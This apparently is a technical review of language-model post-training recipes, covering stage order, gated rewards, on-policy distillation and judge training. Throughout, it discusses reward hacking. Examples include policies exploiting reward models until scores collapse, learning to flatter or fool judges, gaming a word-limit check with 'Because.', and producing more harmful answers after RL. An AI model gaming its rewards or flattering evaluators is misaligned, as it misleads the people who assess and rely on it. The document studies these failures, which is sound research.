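Nemotron-Cascade, the models in the December 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues, reverses the usual position of the judge. After supervised fine-tuning come RLHF, instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering. The paper describes this as a progression from general to specialized, intended to stop general training from overwriting specialized skills. It is also unusually informative, because it reports scores after every stage. These are for the 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without long reasoning:

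| After | Arena-Hard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 | 26.1 |
| RLHF | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 28.2 |
| Instruction following | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 | 28.3 |
| Mathematics | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Competitive programming | 87.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 31.6 |
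| Software engineering | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 | 37.2 |

RLHF raised the Arena-Hard score by 20 points, and the four stages after it lowered the score by only 2.2. Cai and colleagues had seen mathematics training sharply reduce chat performance, but this result shows that such a loss isn't inevitable. It doesn't show whether the later stages corrected any faults learned from the judge's rewards. The score could have stayed high because the answers are better, because they kept a style that judges rate highly, or both. In a comparable RLHF run on the same starting model, controlling for style lowered the score only from 91.0 to 89.4, so style probably accounts for a small part of it. However, style control wouldn't detect flattery or false confidence.

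The most surprising result in the table is that RLHF raised the LiveCodeBench score by 10.5 points, even though its prompts included no mathematics or competitive programming. The stage devoted to competitive programming added 4.1 points. RLHF accounts for 72% to 80% of the total gain on this test in all three models that Wang and colleagues trained.

They say they put RLHF first because it shortened the model's reasoning. Shorter reasoning also let the later stages train on answers that reached a conclusion.

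### Does the judge deserve the credit?

Much of this effect may come from the length limit in the RLHF stage rather than from the reward model's preferences. The reward model normally scores only the final answer, without the reasoning. But if the policy reaches the 12,000-token cap before it finishes reasoning, the reward model scores the whole unfinished text, usually low. Long reasoning therefore lowers the reward, even though the reward model never sees the reasoning in finished responses. A verified stage with the same cap could discourage long reasoning in much the same way.

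The mathematics stage shows that verified training can shorten answers too. It starts with a cap of 24,000 tokens, which initially leaves 30% to 50% of answers unfinished. After about 100 steps, the share falls to around 15%.

Scores after each stage are harder to interpret when several stages could fix the same fault, because the improvement shows up after whichever stage comes first. Suppose rambling lowers the starting model's score on a programming test by 10 points, and either RLHF or mathematics training would fix it. The table would then show a 10-point gain for whichever of the two came first and no gain for the other. The final model would score the same in either order.

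Only a run in the other order can settle this, and Wang and colleagues tried one in an early version of the project, training on mathematics and code before RLHF and instruction following. They changed the order after finding that a model already trained with RLHF started the mathematics stage with stronger reasoning and needed far fewer steps. They don't give scores for the abandoned version.

Another detail in the paper suggests that the gain may have been mainly in speed. During development, the team applied its mathematics recipe to five different 8-billion-parameter checkpoints, and each reached about 90% on AIME 2024 within 500 steps. If the final mathematics score depends so little on the starting checkpoint, a good first stage saves computation without necessarily raising that score. Saving computation is a good reason to choose an order, but it is unrelated to how reliable the rewards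 are.

### How the later stages protected the judge's work

RLHF also caused the largest drop in the table, lowering IFEval by 20.7 points before the instruction-following stage raised it by 40.3. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to RLHF prompts that resembled those in IFEval and a reward model that favoured qualities people like, even when these conflicted with a strict constraint. For example, a user who asks for exactly three sentences may get a fuller, more pleasant answer of five.

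Interference also runs the other way. In early experiments, a stage that rewarded only obedience to the constraints made the model worse at ordinary conversation. The team handled this differently in its two kinds of model. For the model with both modes, it trained instruction following only on quick answers, without long reasoning, where the policy seemed less inclined to exploit the check. For the models that always reason at length, it kept the reward model in the stage:

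reward = 1 + 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) if the answer passes the check, and 0 if it fails

Here z is the reward model's score for the answer, measured in standard deviations above or below the group's average. A passing answer gets a reward of 1.5 if its score is average and 1.73 if its score is one standard deviation above average. A reply such as "Because." that meets a word limit would also pass, but would get only 1.12 if it scored two standard deviations below average. A failing answer can never get a higher reward than a passing one, and among passing answers, those with higher scores get higher rewards.

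This second measure puts a judge inside a stage that most readers would class as verified. It also limits what other developers can conclude from the table, because the Arena-Hard score held up in a sequence designed to protect it, and a plain constraint check in the same position might have lowered it more.

Wang and colleagues use reliability to decide which reward should score which prompts. After the early drop in AIME scores, they removed mathematics and competitive programming prompts from RLHF because the reward model might be less reliable on them than an answer key or a set of tests. A developer can apply this rule whether RLHF comes first, last or in the middle.

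The last stage, software engineering, also doesn't use the most reliable reward in the sequence. A 72-billion-parameter language model acts as the judge, comparing the policy's repair with one a person wrote. The reward is the probability it assigns to "yes" as the answer to whether the two are equivalent. The alternative was a program that measures how similar the two texts are, although two correct repairs can look quite different as text. In a trial on an unfinished 14-billion-parameter model that solved 38.8% of the tasks beforehand, training with the program raised this to at most 41.6%, and training with the judge raised it to 42.3%. The gap is small, but it gives no reason to prefer the program merely because it is a program.

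Entropy also influenced the order. The instruction-following stage made the policy's choices less varied and shortened its reasoning by another 20%, which temporarily reduced accuracy. Wang and colleagues placed this stage before mathematics and code so that sampling at a higher temperature in those stages could restore the variety. But the results were very similar when they skipped it and went straight from RLHF to mathematics, so its exact position may not have mattered much for reasoning.

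### Instruction following before RLHF, and code after it

Three months later, Nvidia changed the order. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, describe a larger model that uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Its sequence alternates between checks and judges:

| Stage | Source of the reward | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction following | Program | About 180 |
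| Science questions, tool use and structured output | Fixed checks | About 70 |
| On-policy distillation | Earlier checkpoints as teachers | 40–50 |
| RLHF | Language model comparing pairs of answers | About 30 |
| Long documents | Language model as judge | About 30 |
| Competitive programming | Tests | – |
| Software engineering | Language model as judge for some tasks, tests for others | – |

The paper says that the best order "is not a universal constant" and depends on the model's behaviour. Better fine-tuning data and harder tasks had changed that behaviour since the first Nemotron-Cascade, so the team looked for a new order. Its rule of thumb is to reduce the harm stages do to one another while prioritising the most important skills.

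Training on constraints could make the model worse at conversation, but the new RLHF stage barely affected how well it followed constraints. The instruction-following stage could therefore come first and be tuned only for its own test, without a reward model to protect conversation, because RLHF could repair the damage afterwards. In the other order, the damage would have come later, with less training left to repair it. In its account of the first stage, the paper reports 83.1% on IFBench, a harder test of instruction following. The finished model, after six further stages, scored 82.9%.

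The same reasoning explains the first recipe. If each stage does the same harm wherever it comes, a developer only has to compare two numbers: what RLHF takes from instruction following if it goes second, and what instruction following takes from conversation if it goes second. In the first Nemotron-Cascade these were 20.7 points on IFEval and 2.1 on Arena-Hard, so RLHF should go first. Wang and colleagues did try the opposite order and report "much worse results", again without figures. In the second model the first number had shrunk to almost nothing, so the better order reversed. (Points on the two tests aren't equivalent, but with a gap this large the choice is easy.)

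Li and colleagues used this backward transfer to order their four tasks. It would favour the same orders even if all the rewards were perfectly reliable, as long as the stages still interfered with each other in the same way.

Several changes may have made RLHF less harmful:

- **A different judge.** The first recipe used a reward model that gave each answer a single score. The second uses a much larger language model that reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring them. Wang and colleagues had suggested that a judge of this kind might respect strict constraints better.
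- **Much less training.** RLHF took about 800 steps in the first recipe and about 30 in the second. Allowing for the number of answers per step, the policy wrote about 819,000 answers in the first case and 61,000 in the second.
- **A KL penalty.** The first recipe had none in this stage. The second sets β to 0.03, explicitly to preserve other skills.
- **One mode of answering.** The second recipe trains RLHF only on answers with long reasoning. Adding quick answers gave slightly better benchmark results but damaged instruction following so much that the team could not fully recover it.

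The team therefore partly created this one-sidedness. If they had included quick answers, RLHF would again have caused a large loss, weakening the case for placing it second. The paper also says that RLHF can partly trade off against instruction following, which is a reason not to assume that "negligible" applies to such judges in general.

Reliability does not easily explain this comparison. Under Chang and colleagues' principle, a judge can move earlier when it becomes harder to game. Nvidia's team moved its judge later, even though the judge had apparently improved. The change was in how much the judge damaged a neighbouring skill.

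Code training comes after RLHF in both versions of Nemotron-Cascade. In the second, it uses only about 3,500 very hard problems and rewards a program only if it passes every test. Yang and colleagues chose this strict reward to avoid reward hacking. It protects the coding stage itself but does little to correct bad habits from RLHF that rarely appear in programming solutions.

Nvidia published this recipe and *Nemotron 3 Super* in the same spring. The two recipes build their RLHF judges from the same model and share much of their training data. One ends with RLHF and the other follows it with training on long documents, programming and software engineering, so even within one company the judge-based stage had no settled position.

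### Preference tuning before verifiable rewards

The recipe in *Tülu 3*, the paper by Lambert and colleagues that named RLVR, also puts preference training first. It follows supervised fine-tuning with DPO on pairs of answers, most of them ranked by a language model, and ends with RLVR. Olmo 3 (2025), a later model from the same institute, keeps this order, although its final stage also includes conversation prompts for which a language model scores the responses.

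These recipes are weaker counterexamples to the reliability argument than Nemotron-Cascade because an early DPO stage gives the policy much less opportunity to exploit a judge's preferences. In DPO the policy learns from a fixed set of pairs. It can pick up a bias already in the pairs, such as a preference for long answers, but it doesn't generate new answers and get rewarded for the ones the judge wrongly scores highly, which is how "python" or an invented policy spread through a model's answers.

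Lambert and colleagues also tried starting RLVR from the model as it was before preference tuning. That model reached a similar level of verifiable reward but moved further from its starting point. The test shows what preference tuning contributes as preparation for RLVR, but not what would happen if preference tuning came afterwards.

The short verified stage at the end of *Tülu 3* is a limited test of whether such training preserves the preferences learned earlier, because it used narrow prompts and a KL penalty that kept the policy close to the preference-tuned model. Long reinforcement learning without such a penalty could affect those preferences very differently.

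### What a recipe can show without the reverse order

| Recipe | Order | Main reason given | Evidence about order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Verified reasoning, fine-tuning, verified reasoning, then preferences mixed in | Longer preference training led to reward hacking | Scores after each step |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | Mixed environments with a judge, software engineering, RLHF | Slow software tasks, better interaction at the end | None |
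| Qwen3 | Verified reasoning, fine-tuning, general mixture | Reasoning first, then wider use | Scores after each stage |
| *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* | Mathematics, code, mathematics | More reliable and faster checks, benefit to code | Mathematics training alone improves code |
| Wang and colleagues | RLHF, instruction following, mathematics, code, software engineering | Shorter answers before reasoning | Scores after each stage, two other orders tried without published scores |
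| Yang and colleagues | Instruction following, mixture, distillation, RLHF, long documents, code, software engineering | Least interference between stages | Description of which stages harm which |
| *Tülu 3* | Preference tuning, RLVR | Final improvement of checkable skills | RLVR with and without preference tuning before it |

One successful recipe is enough to refute a claim that an order can't work. Nemotron-Cascade refutes the claims that verified training necessarily destroys what a model learned from judge-based rewards, and that reasoning training has to come before RLHF for a model to reason well. R1 and Qwen3, which use the opposite order, show that a model can be trained on preference rewards late and keep nearly all of its mathematical ability.

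Scores after each stage are more useful because they measure what one stage did to a particular model. In Nemotron-Cascade, the two stages after the mathematics stage lowered the AIME 2025 score by 1.8 points. A developer planning a similar sequence can use that as a rough estimate of the loss. Small changes deserve little weight because each sequence is a single run, and Wang and colleagues attribute many of the later differences to variation between evaluations and the choice of checkpoint. The 20-point changes in Arena-Hard and IFEval are far too large for that explanation.

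These recipes don't show how the same model would have turned out with its stages in another order. Comparing two recipes doesn't help much, because so much else differs. Between the two versions of Nemotron-Cascade, Nvidia changed the pretrained model, the fine-tuning data, the judge, the length of RLHF and the KL penalty along with the order. The second model is much better at programming, but we can't tell from the two papers how much of that improvement, if any, comes from moving instruction following.

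Most of the reasons in the table also explain only one decision in one project. Developers settle on an order after trying alternatives that they rarely describe, and a team that tries several will naturally publish the one that happened to do best. When developers explain the choice, they mention interference, length, speed and the resources needed for checking at least as often as the reliability of the reward. DeepSeek decides how long to run the judge based on its concern about reward hacking, and Nvidia decides which prompts its reward model scores based on its concern that the model is unreliable. Only *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* and *Rufus-Air* use reliability to decide which stage comes first.

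Wang and colleagues ran the RLHF and instruction-following stages in both orders, and tried mathematics and code both before and after RLHF. The most valuable missing evidence may therefore already exist in the scores from the abandoned runs. Together with the number of steps in each stage, those scores would allow a direct comparison of stage orders in the development of a released model.

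## Mixing the rewards, merging specialists and training the judge

Some developers arrange training so that they don't have to choose an order. The most direct way is to put both verifiable and judge-scored prompts in every batch. A program scores the mathematics answers, a judge scores the conversations, and the model learns from both in each update. Since GRPO compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt, developers don't have to decide how to weigh judge scores against correct mathematics answers.

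### Both rewards in one stage

DeepSeek adopted this method after R1. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a single stage that combines reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences. Rules score the reasoning and agent tasks, and a language model scores everything else using a rubric for each prompt. DeepSeek says it uses one stage to balance performance across domains and avoid catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills that a sequence of stages can cause. It does not report training the same model in separate stages for comparison.

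The model also began this stage with most of its skills in place. DeepSeek had trained specialists in six domains, including mathematics, programming and web search, and fine-tuned the final model on examples those specialists generated. The fine-tuning brought the model close to the specialists' performance, and the mixed stage closed the remaining gap. A mixed stage can therefore improve and preserve existing skills, but this doesn't show whether it would also have taught them.

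V3.2 trained for thousands of steps with a judge in the mix, compared with only 400 for R1. The judge had also changed, so the longer run doesn't show that mixing makes a judge safe, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. Egashira and colleagues prevented the worst collapse by using a correct checker on every second step, but that checker scored the same sums as the faulty one. In a mixed batch, the answer key isn't used to score the conversations, so it can't correct for a judge that rewards flattery. The judge's reliability still matters because the developer has to choose what share of the batch it should score.

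Mixing also makes the KL penalty harder to set. DeepSeek found that domains benefit from different penalty strengths (β), and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. With separate stages, a developer can change β between them, but in a mixed run the developer must set it for each kind of prompt or accept a compromise. Mixing beat a good stage order in Yang and colleagues' experiments with verifiable domains, but not in *OMNI-THINKER*.

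### One model that answers and judges

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mixes the rewards and makes the policy its own judge. Each batch contains problems with known answers, sets of answers that people or other models have already ranked, and open-ended prompts. A program checks the policy's answers to the problems. The policy earns a reward for scoring the ranked answers in the right order. For each open-ended prompt, it writes eight answers, scores them itself, and trains on those scores.

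The reward for ranking is a standard measure called Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / number of pairs

Suppose the correct ranking is A, B, C and the policy scores them 9, 6 and 7. It correctly ranks A above B and A above C, but wrongly ranks C above B. The reward is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with different mixtures of the three kinds of data, and compared the results with a policy whose judge was a separately trained model:

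| Training data | AlpacaEval | Mathematics average | Skill as a judge (RewardBench) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three kinds | 44.8 | 35.7 | – |
| No open-ended prompts | 31.4 | 35.0 | 85.2 |
| No problems with known answers | 43.1 | 28.6 | 84.7 |
| No ranked answers | – | – | 62.4 |
| Separate judge | 42.2 | 32.7 | 83.6 |

The full mixture did better than the separate judge on both AlpacaEval and mathematics. But the policy with the separate judge also trained on reasoning and open-ended prompts together, so the comparison tests the choice of judge, not whether mixing works better than training in stages.

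The paper's summary also credits the method with producing a better judge, which scored 85.2 on RewardBench against 83.6. The 85.2 came from a model that was trained without open-ended prompts and did badly on AlpacaEval, not from the model that scored 44.8. Lu and colleagues attribute the improvement to training on reasoning problems, but a model trained without any scored 84.7, so their contribution looks small. The ranked answers matter far more. Without them, the model was only slightly better at judging than before training, when it scored 57.2.

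Lu and colleagues leave out the open-ended prompts for the first 100 steps, so that the policy learns to judge from known answers and rankings before its own judgments are used as rewards. This warm-up follows the argument for putting reliable rewards first, but on a small scale. They report no run without it, so its effect is unknown.

### Counting style only in correct answers

A developer can also combine a check and a judge in the reward for a single answer. In Wang and colleagues' instruction-following reward, the reward model's score counts only if the answer passes the program's check.

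The gate confines the judge's mistakes to answers that pass, but its protection weakens as the policy improves. In their formula, a passing answer earns 1.73 if the reward model scores it one standard deviation above average and 1.27 if it scores it one below. Suppose the judge likes half of the passing answers and dislikes the other half:

| Answers that pass | Advantage if passed and liked | Advantage if passed and disliked | Advantage if failed |
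| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 of 8 | +1.28 | +0.68 | −0.98 |
| 8 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | – |

When half of the answers fail, most of the signal depends on whether an answer passes, and even an answer the judge dislikes is reinforced if it passes. When all of them pass, the judge's score alone determines which answers are discouraged, and the difference between liked and disliked answers grows from 0.60 to 2.00. If the judge prefers long answers, the policy now learns to write them. The difference grows because of the division by the standard deviation, so a developer can avoid this by only subtracting the group's average.

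*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection, describes a stricter gate. A program checks a constraint, such as a word limit, and a judge assesses whether the answer addresses the request. The reward is 1 if the answer passes both checks and 0 otherwise. The program is more reliable than the judge but can't measure whether an answer addresses the request. Reflection added the judge because training with the program alone taught the model to avoid the task, for example by replying "Because."

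When an answer must meet every criterion to earn a reward, the judge's errors add up. Some of Beam's prompts have about 22 criteria, and a judge must pass the answer on all of them. If the judge wrongly rejects 2% of the criteria that an answer meets, and these errors are independent, a faultless answer earns the reward only 0.98²² = 64% of the time. Reflection still found that this reward produced more fully correct answers than averaging the criteria. The model's IFBench score rose by 24.7% during reinforcement learning, but several kinds of instruction training contributed, so the gain can't be attributed to this reward alone.

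In *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) compare training with and without a gated style reward, though a program measures the style instead of a judge. During reinforcement learning, the version of their coding model that should answer directly began to think aloud, with phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". They reduced the reward for correct answers in proportion to the number of such words. Wrong answers earn nothing, so the penalty can't make a concise wrong answer score higher than a rambling correct one.

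Near the end of training, the average mathematics answer contained 7.3 of these words without the penalty and 0.6 with it. The rate per 1,000 characters fell less, from 0.75 to 0.21, which implies that the answers also became much shorter. The penalty worked as intended, but it was easy for the policy to satisfy, and a word count is a simpler target than a judge's opinion of style.

### Merging specialists token by token

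Another approach gives each kind of reward its own model. One specialist trains on mathematics and code, another on conversation, and neither can damage the other's skills because they share no parameters during training. The developer then has to combine them in one model. Increasingly, developers do this through on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a specialist, the teacher, scores every token:

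signal for a token = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

Suppose the student is counting the numbers from 1 to 100 that neither 2 nor 5 divides, and writes "so there are 50":

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "so" | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.47 |
| "there" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| "50" | 0.40 | 0.02 | −3.00 |

The update makes "so" slightly more likely and "50" much less likely. GRPO would have given every token the same negative advantage. Averaged over tokens sampled from the student, the signal equals minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, so it reaches its maximum of zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. This step uses no answer key or judge.

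The method spread quickly in 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement-learning stage of V3.2 with on-policy distillation from specialists. By September, in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company described fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation as standard. *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialists with the verifier rewards switched off. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), on a model small enough for phones, explicitly cites the order of stages as a reason for using the method. The model's developers did not want the final policy to depend on which domain came first, and they worried that training on all domains together would make the updates compete. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt at such joint training, which the team found hard to balance.

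DeepSeek's reports don't compare the two methods under controlled conditions. *SMOPD* (2026) cites earlier work in which merging specialists by distillation beat mixing the rewards, training in successive stages, and averaging the models' parameters. That is the most direct evidence against using stages at all, though it covers only one sequence of stages, and another might do better.

A smaller experiment supports separate training even without distillation. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on questions whose answers were either numbers or more complex expressions such as matrices. Training on both types together gave an average of 29.9 over several tests, below the 31.8 from training on expressions alone. Training a separate model on each type and averaging the two models' parameters gave 33.2. Every question had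 a reference answer, so mixing can cause interference even when no reward depends on a judge's opinion.

### What the merged model keeps

Reflection reports the most detailed results for two specialists with very different rewards. Its agentic expert learned coding, mathematics and tool use, while its alignment expert learned conversation, safety and when to admit ignorance, largely from judges. The two experts serve as teachers, and each kind of task is assigned between them with fixed probabilities. Coding always goes to the agentic expert, conversation always goes to the alignment expert, and instruction following is split equally.

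| Test | Agentic expert | Alignment expert | Merged model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 80.6 | – | 81.1 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| AIME 2026 | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| IFBench | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

The merged model keeps nearly all of its expert teachers' performance, and it slightly exceeds the better teacher on the tests that both supervise. Before distillation, Reflection fine-tuned the student on both teachers' training data and on answers the teachers had written, and found this important for reaching their level.

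The team also looked for what it calls split-braining, in which the student behaves like one teacher or the other depending on superficial features of the prompt. The student still solved hard reasoning problems when the team hid them in ordinary conversations. But it sometimes ignored a small change, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger signs of a conversation before it behaved as the alignment expert had taught it. A user who asks for a proof in a friendly tone may therefore get a correct proof in a style that doesn't suit the conversation.

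*Branch and Consolidate* (2026) notes that distilling from new teachers may also erode what the student already knows, and that Nvidia dealt with this in Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier checkpoint of the student as an extra teacher. Nvidia used a similar repair in the middle of Nemotron-Cascade 2, so distillation doesn't always replace stages. The developer also has to train several large models, run them as teachers, and choose which one supervises each kind of task.

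### Whether a judge's faults reach the student

None of these reports measures whether the merged model inherits faults that a specialist learned from a judge, but the training signal suggests it would. Suppose the alignment expert opens 60% of its answers with praise for the question, because its judge scored such answers higher, and the student opens 10% of its answers this way. Whenever the student writes the praise, it gets a signal of ln(0.6 / 0.1) = +1.79. The signal disappears only when the student praises the question as often as the expert does, because the student is trained to match the expert, faults included.

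The student would pick up a habit more slowly if it almost never showed that habit itself, because it would have few chances to learn from it. Reflection's initial fine-tuning removes much of this protection, since the student copies the experts' answers. The KMed team's version may also pass on such habits more easily. Its signal compares the specialist with the model the specialist started from, which isolates whatever the specialist learned in training, including from a judge's mistakes.

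On the other hand, the student learns to match its teacher, so it doesn't keep finding new weaknesses in a judge, as a policy trained against one can. This roughly limits the harm to faults the teacher already has, which the developer can look for before merging.

Reflection's experience shows why this is useful. In the first version of its alignment recipe, the expert's conversation scores peaked early and then collapsed as the expert exploited the reward model. In a later version, the scores plateaued. Reflection used stronger judges and better comparison answers, then added penalties for padding and for questions that put off answering. It could discard the failed experts without losing any coding skill, because that skill was in another model.

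Reflection collected new human ratings every two weeks on answers from the latest checkpoints to check whether the judge still agreed with people. Its automated comparison predicted that the merged model would beat GLM-5.2 in 56.5% of conversations, and human raters preferred it in 56.3%. This close match suggests that the model wasn't exploiting the judge in obvious ways, but it can't rule out a fault that raters also like, such as a confident tone in a wrong answer.

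Using a separate teacher for each kind of task also doesn't guarantee that a habit learned on one kind won't appear in others. Reflection trained its alignment expert on some tool-use tasks that required asking a simulated user for missing information, and the expert then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. This happened within one specialist, but the merged model also uses the same parameters for everything, so habits could spread there too.

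With merging, therefore, the developer no longer has to decide which reward comes last, but still has to know how reliable the judge is to decide how long to train the judged specialist and whether to use it at all. Reflection also considered the judge's reliability on individual tasks. It found that judges become less reliable as documents get longer, so it generated documents from a database and checked the answers against that database.

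### Training the judge before the policy

A developer can also train the judge with verifiable rewards. Aggarwal and colleagues, most of them at Meta, call their version RLLM, for reinforcement learning with a language model as reward model. They took mathematics problems whose answers were too complex for a simple program to compare, and had the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, write 16 answers to each. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled each answer right or wrong. They then trained Qwen3-32B as a judge with GRPO, giving it a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the label and 0 otherwise.

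A program can compare two verdicts perfectly, but the labels come from a model, GPT-OSS-120B. If that model accepts a certain kind of mistake, training rewards the judge for accepting it too.

In the next stage, the policy trained on 3,000 problems with the judge's scores as its only reward. The judge didn't see the reference answers. The results are averages over five mathematics competitions and a separate physics test:

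| Source of the reward | Mathematics | Physics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| Best conventional reward model | 36.1 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as judge, without training | 38.8 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge, without training | 41.3 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-32B as judge, without training | 41.9 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-32B as judge, after training | 43.4 | 18.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from using a large judge that reasons before it scores. Training that judge adds only 1.5 points in mathematics, nearly all from one competition, the 2024 HMMT, where the score rose from 26.7 to 33.3. On the other four competitions, the policies averaged 45.9 with the trained judge and 45.7 with the untrained one. The gain in physics is more encouraging, since the policy's training here included no physics problems.

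The comparison with rule-based checkers is a stronger result. On problems that such a checker can handle, training with the checker and an answer key gave a score of 39.6, while training with the judge and no key gave 41.2. On the harder-to-check problems, where both had reference answers, the checker gave 35.7 and the judge 43.2. A checker that rejects correct expressions gives too few rewards for the model to learn much, so the judge is the better reward for these problems.

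Training the judge helped only when it learned from the policy's own answers. When it learned from the answers of a Llama model or a larger Qwen model, its accuracy on similar answers improved, but the policy ended at 41.1 or 40.4, slightly below the result with the untrained judge. A judge, like preference data, can therefore go out of date during a long verified stage, so the developer would have to train it after that stage or keep training it along with the policy.

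Moonshot AI took the second approach with Kimi K2 (2025). Throughout training, it also used the policy's answers to prompts with verifiable rewards to update the critic, the model that judges the policy's open-ended answers. The company hoped that continually learning from objective results would also make the critic better at judging subjective ones.

Aggarwal and colleagues did not train a judge for open-ended tasks, so their results can't confirm this. Their judge was an untrained Qwen3-1.7B, which compared pairs of answers from a policy that had started as a copy of it. The policy's length-controlled score on AlpacaEval rose from 37.5 to 43.9, compared with 43.0 when the better of two conventional reward models was used instead. On Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, the score rose from 6.4 to 8.5, while neither reward model improved it. On creative writing, one of the reward models did slightly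 better than the untrained judge. These scores also come from language models, including GPT-4.1, which Liu and colleagues' policies learned to fool.

In mathematics, hidden answer keys would have revealed a policy that won approval for wrong work. Advice and fiction have no answer keys, so a developer who trains a judge on mathematics and then uses it to assess them still needs people to read the answers.

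### Leaving the judge out

Kojic and colleagues avoided most of these problems with Mellum 2, a coding model from the software company JetBrains, by training almost entirely on rewards that a program can check. The exception is a language-model judge for free-form answers. A single training mixture combines roughly 260,000 prompts covering code, mathematics, tool use, instruction following, logic and general knowledge.

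The model that answers directly improved at the checked skills. Its average on the 2025 and 2026 AIME rose from 29.9 to 41.7, and its IFEval score rose from 69.3 to 75.8. In JetBrains' own comparisons, judges preferred its answers to those of Qwen2.5-7B 68.1% of the time, up from 66.7%. Training a coding assistant without preference rewards apparently didn't make it worse at conversation.

Some skills that the rewards didn't measure got worse. The share of harmful requests that produced a harmful answer rose from 8.4% to 23.1% in the version that answers directly, and from 12.2% to 20.6% in the version that reasons at length. The direct version also became worse at noticing false premises in questions, falling from 24% to 18%. Kojic and colleagues describe the loss of safety as a known effect of preference optimization, although their reinforcement learning had no preference stage. A simpler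 explanation is that the model earned rewards for completing tasks and none for refusing them.

A developer who trains without a judge does not have to decide how to order verified and judged stages, and faces far less risk that the policy will learn to flatter a grader. But a reward can score code reliably without teaching the model when to refuse. Kojic and colleagues leave the decline in safety for future versions to correct, which will require a reward or set of examples that covers refusals and may well involve a judge.
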